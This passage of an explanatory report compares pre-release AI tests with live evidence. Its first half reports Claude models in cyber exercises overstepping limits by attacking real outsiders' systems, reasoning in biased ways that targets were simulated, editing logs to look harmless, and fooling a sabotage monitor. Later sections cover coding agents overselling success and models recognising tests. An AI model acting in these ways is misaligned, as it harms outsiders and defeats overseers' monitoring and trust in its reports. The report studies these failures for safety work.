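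Reminders of the rules also worked, but their effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the message, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

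Opus 4.7 had not made Mythos 5's mistake about reality. When Anthropic asked, at various points in its attack, whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it assumed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately:

| Change to the record | Any contact with the company's system | Attempts to change data, get past a login or scan |
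|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Proof that the business had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system refusing access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, while more evidence that the company was real made little, because the model had already identified it as real. A tester who had seen only the Mythos 5 incident might have tried to make the real world easier to recognise, which would have done little for Opus 4.7. Its mistake was also easy to expose. Every time Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, the model answered that it had none.

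The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same bias governed every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

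### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Based on the models' statements, it thought they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone.

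The experiments gave Anthropic several reasons to doubt the July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, but the model attacked just as often. It also acknowledged possible real harm more often when Anthropic described its answers as a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%. The explanation never fitted Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real, or the early Opus 4.6, whose reasoning never described its surroundings as simulated.

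Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, and to *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. A better network configuration would have prevented the incidents but would not have corrected either fault.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, so the tests don't establish that it knew the environment was real and lied about it. In 44 of 234 actions where the model's written reasoning called the environment simulated, tools that translate its internal activity into words suggested that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The resampling experiments are also limited, because they restart the model after it has already spent a long time on the wrong course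 and because language models graded most of the results.

Reasoning like Mythos 5's can also mislead anyone who reads it to check on the model. Anthropic ran the incident through an internal monitor that uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but it flagged about half when the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The monitor had accepted the statement that nothing was real, much as Anthropic had in July.

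### Telling the model that the person was real

UK AISI investigated its own incident separately and published the results in October. Its researchers used *compaction*, in which a model writes a summary when it is running out of space for its record, then continues from that summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from it in a simulation with no internet access.

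The original summary described real people as "personas", so a mistaken assumption can remain in a summary after the evidence for and against it is gone. The researchers replaced this wording in every version, then added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. Yet with 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, the same rate as with none.

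UK AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The model continued in 3 of 25 runs. The direct prohibition therefore prevented most attacks, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one plain statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The difference may be due to where the statements appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result, while UK AISI put its statements in a long summary of earlier work, and Anthropic's reminders became much less effective after a few turns. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 had gone further in UK AISI's case and was about to submit the code. Nobody has tested these explanations by putting the same statement in both places.

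When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, the model's answers contained many bad arguments. It often took a project file with instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an artificial character, although many human programmers keep such a file. It argued that a well-designed exercise must have a solution, so the person blocking the solution must be part of the exercise. It sometimes cited the year 2026 as proof of a simulation, although the year really was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas if the mistakes had been random, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion.

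Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When UK AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, studies the nine Mythos 5 runs in which the model acted against outsiders. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises its verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. This is harsher than Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents, which found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. Those findings did not hold for the model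 in general. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and one run left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they more often recognise a test.

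Independent findings would help, since each organisation has been investigating its own test and Anthropic its own models. METR agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. UK AISI is also giving METR its records for a separate review. METR does not appear to have published findings from either by early December 2026. It did publish *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's report, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's account of the incidents.

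### Training in simulated worlds

Anthropic's main suggestion is that Mythos 5 favoured the idea of a simulation because of its training. Models learn to act as agents largely by practising on imitation websites, programs and networks. Since those settings usually are simulated, a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. It may also learn that reckless actions in a simulation have no bad consequences.

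Anthropic found examples of this in the training records. In one task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most such cases came from computer-use tasks in which a fault blocked the intended solution, as in several of the real incidents. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes combined this kind of reasoning with reckless or dishonest behaviour.

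The evidence that this caused the incidents is weak. If training had rewarded the habit, the habit should have become more common as training went on, but in the affected group of tasks it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late. The late figure for Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21%, although Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5 in most later tests. Rare examples can still influence a model, but these rates don't explain why Mythos 5 was worse.

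UK AISI suggests a broader cause, which is that training may favour models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. This would also explain why the two Opus models in Anthropic's incidents justified their attacks without claiming to be in a simulation. The two hypotheses are compatible. A drive to finish the task could explain why a model looks for an excuse, and practice in simulations could explain why Mythos 5's excuse was so often that it was in one. UK AISI had no access to the training process and calls its evidence relatively indirect.

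There is better evidence about what reduces the fault. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and one without, and released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

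That comparison is fairly convincing because both versions started from the same point in training. But Anthropic measured the bias in simulated scenarios, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network.

### Repeating the incidents safely

Four incidents and ten bad runs are too few to measure how often a model will do this, and nobody can responsibly repeat them on the real internet. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's conduct in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Those tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed real and simulated cues and could not be solved within its rules. Anthropic has since built one, with an AI auditor simulating the internet.

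In 82% of the simulated runs, Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

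This time the model was right that it was in a simulation. Another model had written the people, and nothing outside the test could be harmed. A high rate in such a test can mean that the model is dangerous, or that it correctly recognized a simulation and behaved as it never would with real people. A realistic enough test would settle the question, but that realism is hard to achieve, and Anthropic admits that its auditor's messages may read like a language model's.

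If a model does harm only when it thinks nothing is real, its rate of harm in real use depends on how often it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one and how often it then does harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model judges a simulated environment to be simulated in 80% of runs and does harm in 40% of those, for an overall rate of 32%. If it mistakes 5% of comparable real situations for simulations, and again does harm in 40% of those, its rate there would be 2%. If it mistakes 60% of them, the rate would be 24%. The result of the simulated test would be 32% in both cases, because the test contains no real situations to misjudge.

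Even this calculation may be too simple for Mythos 5. In the resampling experiment, its likelihood of acting hardly changed when it became more likely to state that its target might be real. Its stated belief may therefore be a poor predictor of when it will do harm.

UK AISI built a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios. Comparing it with Anthropic's shows how much the results depend on the design:

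| Model | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in both tests, which is good evidence of a real difference. But the two newest models look like a serious concern in the first test and almost safe in the second. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, including faking an identity, and its auditor tried to provoke them. UK AISI's figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of that model's runs ended early when they reached a length limit.

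Evaluation awareness may explain part of the newer models' low rates. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in 2% of UK AISI's runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. UK AISI therefore can't tell how much of their improvement is real.

GPT-6 Astra is even harder to judge. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the later comparison, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra had done better than Sol in OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their permitted target. But in 89% of UK AISI's runs, Astra correctly said that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a target it believed was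 real.

Replaying the records of the actual incidents avoids part of this problem, because the evidence in them came from the real internet. Anthropic started several models from the point in the record just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. In replays of the research model's record, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75%. A model that calls the environment in these records simulated is wrong, as the original models were. But it is continuing another model's work, and it takes only one turn, whereas the original run lasted for hours.

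## What is learned only after release

Anthropic could replay its incidents with real evidence only because its models had already reached the real internet. A system in ordinary use produces such evidence every day. Its developer doesn't have to imitate the customers, their files or the consequences of a mistake, so most of the environment mismatch disappears. Some mismatch can remain, because the recorded use may involve different people, different roads or an older model than the ones the developer wants to know about.

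Developers have several ways to limit the harm a system can do while they learn from it. In *silent running*, the new system gets the same inputs as the one already in use, but nobody acts on its output. In *internal use*, a company's staff work with a model before customers can. In a *staged release*, the developer first releases the system to a small share of users or in one city, then widens access if it works well. If the developer picks the first users at random, it can also compare them with everyone else, as in a randomised trial. Monitoring has to continue after full release because some problems appear slowly or affect very few people.

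### From patients' records to patients

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) comes close to silent running. Researchers had a language model review the medication of 277 patients in the English health service. They used past records, so the model's advice reached nobody. They chose patients with simple to very complex cases from the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside.

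Language models often match doctors on medical benchmarks. The model here failed mainly in reasoning about the context of each case, rather than in its knowledge of drugs. It applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, misunderstood how healthcare works in practice, and was too confident when the evidence was uncertain. Exam questions can easily miss these faults because they usually supply the relevant facts and have one right answer. A range of leading models showed the same faults. The researchers chose patients to cover different levels of risk, so the share of errors among the 277 is not an estimate of the share among ordinary patients.

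Silent running can't show what doctors would do with the advice, or whether patients would benefit. It also works badly for a system whose actions change what happens next. If a silent self-driving program would have taken a different turn from the human driver, the rest of the drive no longer shows what the program would have met.

The next step is to let the system affect people under supervision. Google Research had patients talk to its medical system AMIE while human supervisors stood ready to stop the conversation but never needed to. This is encouraging, but a small study can't rule out occasional danger. Even if 100 conversations pass without a stop, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%.

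OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a larger deployment. Over about 40,000 visits to a Kenyan chain of clinics, clinicians who used an AI assistant made fewer errors. Showing that patients became healthier would require separate evidence, since many errors do no lasting harm.

### A medical test that was mistaken for live use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study to show that benchmark scores don't predict behaviour in use. The report describes unsafe or ambiguous answers "across more than 300,000 real interactions", but those interactions were tests.

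In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 6,234 licensed American nurses and doctors evaluate more than 307,000 calls with an AI agent. The agent educates patients, follows up after treatment and handles administration, but does not diagnose. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, calls these "test calls" and counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), from the same company, also describes the study as taking place before real-world deployment.

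The study is therefore quite strong evidence, but of the kind gathered before release. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version of the agent to 99.38% in the fourth. The share of advice that could have caused severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before falling to 0.00%. Thousands of clinicians will find faults that a few hundred benchmark questions miss. But unlike a nurse who calls to test the agent, a frightened patient may not know which details matter.

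The final 0.00% also doesn't rule out severe errors across the number of calls the agent will handle. Even if all 307,000 test calls had used the last version and none had involved advice that could cause severe harm, the true rate of such advice could still be about 1 in 100,000 calls. The company has since reported more than 115 million live calls, and at that rate over 1,000 of them would have involved such advice. It also says that live calls revealed failures that curated data misses. The company sells the agent, so an outside review of those failures would be more convincing than its own account.

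### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

A company can observe a model in real work without giving it to customers. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) summarises Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected cyber defenders. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. According to the paper, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use.

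Anthropic's reports describe several incidents with early versions of the model. One version, asked to end a single evaluation job, also shut down others. In another case, the model published internal code on a public website against the user's intent. Verma and Tkeshelashvili do not match each incident to the stage that revealed it, so it is unclear which ones the review missed. Anthropic found the final version greatly improved, but said reckless and deceptive behaviour did "not appear to be completely absent".

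A day is a short time to test an agent that may work for long periods with network access. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of agent work. A review that runs for 1,000 agent-hours has only about a 10% chance of finding it, while staff who run agents for 50,000 hours should expect to see it about five times. Evaluation awareness could also explain why a review misses a fault, since a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. A longer review would help to find rare faults but would not necessarily solve the problem of evaluation awareness.

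Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should still test models before release but rely mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring. The case partly supports this. It is good evidence that a 24-hour review was too short, but a longer review based on real internal tasks might have caught some of the same behaviour.

Internal use has advantages as a stage of release because the company can keep complete logs, its staff know how to report odd behaviour, and it can withdraw the model quickly. But the company can't take back code that the model has already published. And if the worry is that a model will sabotage an AI company's own research, giving the model to staff is already deployment, because the company is the target environment.

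### What programmers kept

Benchmarks also leave out much of what coding agents do in real use. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with agents, mostly Claude Code. The programmers had installed a tool that links each session to the code they saved, so the researchers could trace individual lines.

Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% reached the saved code. Programmers deleted about 30%, and 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand had not reappeared in any form. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of their prompts. In one exchange, which closely resembles the booking example, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

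A user who objects may only want a different style, so an objection doesn't always mean failure. An AI grader scored 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. In the forum author's small browser tests, agents falsely claimed success in more than half of the runs. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is a good reason not to use a rate from a difficult test to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

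The records leave out some of the worst sessions, because the tool never publishes the log if a programmer abandons the agent's work entirely. Nobody knows what share of sessions end this way, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 20%, and those sessions scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

The records also contain faults that users may not have noticed. In sessions where agents wrote almost all the code, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Yet users kept a larger share of the agents' code in those sessions than when they wrote some of the code themselves. The code may have suited their purposes better, or they may have checked it less. Differences in the kinds of projects could also explain part of the gap in vulnerabilities. A company that measured only how much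 code users kept would have missed the higher rate of vulnerabilities.

Live records are also hard to compare over time. The share of agents' code that survived rose quickly from 44.3% in the April 2026 version of the data to the September figure. Over the same period, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or newer users may have brought easier work. The volunteers are early adopters with public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, so the figures may not hold for a bank's private code.

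### City streets and freeways

Self-driving cars have one of the best live safety records of any AI system. By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

To make this comparison fairer, the company reweights the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that second correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

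But the human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its public breakdown divides the 271.3 million miles by city, not by road type, so readers can't tell how many were on freeways. About 89% came from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and none of the cities covered gets much snow. The total also combines miles from many software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one.

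Even this many miles are too few to establish how often the cars are involved in fatal crashes. If human drivers in these cities have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would average 2.7 over this distance, and would have none about 7% of the time by chance. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, though it includes them in its other categories.

The limits of the record began to matter in November 2026. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident on another freeway, where a driverless car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into work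 zones an imminent hazard and barred the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. A car that endangers workers by driving into a closed lane doesn't count toward a crash rate if it hits nobody. A low crash rate on city streets is also weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, because the record includes few such cases.

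Waymo had introduced freeway driving in stages. In April it was still testing on Austin's freeways with a safety driver, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). By November it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The staged rollout limited how many people the fault could affect, and the company could withdraw the freeway service while its cars kept running on city streets.

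Staging did not prevent the fault from recurring, however. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second freeway halt of the year. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. Waymo presumably had some evidence that the correction worked before it resumed freeway driving, but that evidence did not carry over to the closure on Route 101.

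### Staged evaluation in healthcare

Raman and colleagues, whose formula divides the gap between a benchmark and real use among its assumptions, also propose an order in which to test those assumptions. Their procedure, called *staged evaluation*, has five steps:

1. Choose a benchmark, list its assumptions and compare them with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations that could show whether the assumptions about wording and conversation hold.
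3. Measure how much the model's performance falls under those conditions, and improve the model if it falls too far.
4. Rank the assumptions about what people will do with the answers, giving priority to those that could matter most and have the least evidence behind them.
5. Test the most important of these in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

For the first step, Raman and colleagues suggest that every benchmark come with a standard form called a *BenchmarkCard*. In the patient chatbot example, the form would have recorded that experienced doctors wrote and reviewed the cases, that each case contained all the necessary information, and that the model made the final decision. A hospital could have seen before any trial that none of these conditions would fully hold for its patients.

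When an assumption fails, the hospital can sometimes change the setting instead of the model. If patients ignore the model's good advice, for instance, reminders might bring their decisions closer to it.

Raman and colleagues put deployment at the end of the procedure, once the remaining gap is small enough. A hospital could also use the steps to widen access gradually, much as drug trials move from a few volunteers to many. It might first run the system without showing anyone its advice, then show the advice only to nurses, and let patients see it after a trial in one clinic. Before each expansion, the hospital would have tested the assumption it relies on with a smaller group.

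The obvious objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that the early steps need only a few samples from real use and can show which expensive trials are unnecessary. They are partly right, but small samples can miss moderate losses. With 50 real conversations and 83% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 points, nearly as large as the 12-point loss from patients' wording. The procedure also lets practitioners decide how large a gap to accept. They should decide this before seeing the results, because a hospital that has already paid for a system will be tempted to accept a larger gap.

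Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the forms improve decisions. They also say that coding doesn't have this problem because sandbox tests represent real use. The evidence from FeatureLoop and METR's maintainers suggests otherwise, and a list of assumptions would probably help software teams too.

### When live evidence comes too late

The main argument against relying on evidence from live use is that somebody may get hurt before anyone learns anything. The people at risk may not even be users, as with the construction workers on Route 101, who had not agreed to help test a car.

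Some problems are almost impossible to find before release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of medicines, whose side effects can depend on complex interactions in groups that trials barely covered. Evidence gathered after release can also improve later tests. When a US database of medical device incidents revealed failures that depended on patients' race, health officials issued guidance on including more varied groups in trials.

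Defenders of evidence from live use reply that a small, reversible release limits the harm done while learning. Suppose a new model causes a harmful failure in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. A release limited to 30,000 sessions would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and would produce three on average. A full release with 10 million sessions would produce about 1,000. If the developer notices the first failure and withdraws the model, the small release prevents nearly all of that harm.

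That calculation assumes that somebody reports every failure. If users report only one in ten, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions for the same chance of hearing about one, and by then about 30 people will have had a harmful failure. If nobody can recognise the failure, as with a subtle security hole, the developer may learn nothing from a longer trial. Small releases therefore work best for frequent, visible faults that the developer can undo, such as a wrong hour on a confirmation page.

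Limited trials offer much less protection against harms that build up slowly than against those that appear quickly. A few weeks of good results from an AI companion can't show what years of use do to a lonely person, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little long-term research on such use. Other harms depend on scale. If only one hospital uses a model with a blind spot, doctors elsewhere may catch the mistake. A trial in that hospital can't show what happens when every hospital uses the model and the same mistake may go unnoticed everywhere.

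Once people have copied the weights of an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw them, and others can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. Releasing the model to a small group first gives no protection if one recipient can pass it to everyone else.

The reply also doesn't work when a single failure would be a catastrophe. A developer can't responsibly release a model to find out whether it helps people make a pandemic virus. A limited release also doesn't protect against a model that hides bad aims until it has more power. For these risks, developers have to decide based on tests they know are incomplete, and limit what the model can do or who can use it when those tests leave too much doubt.
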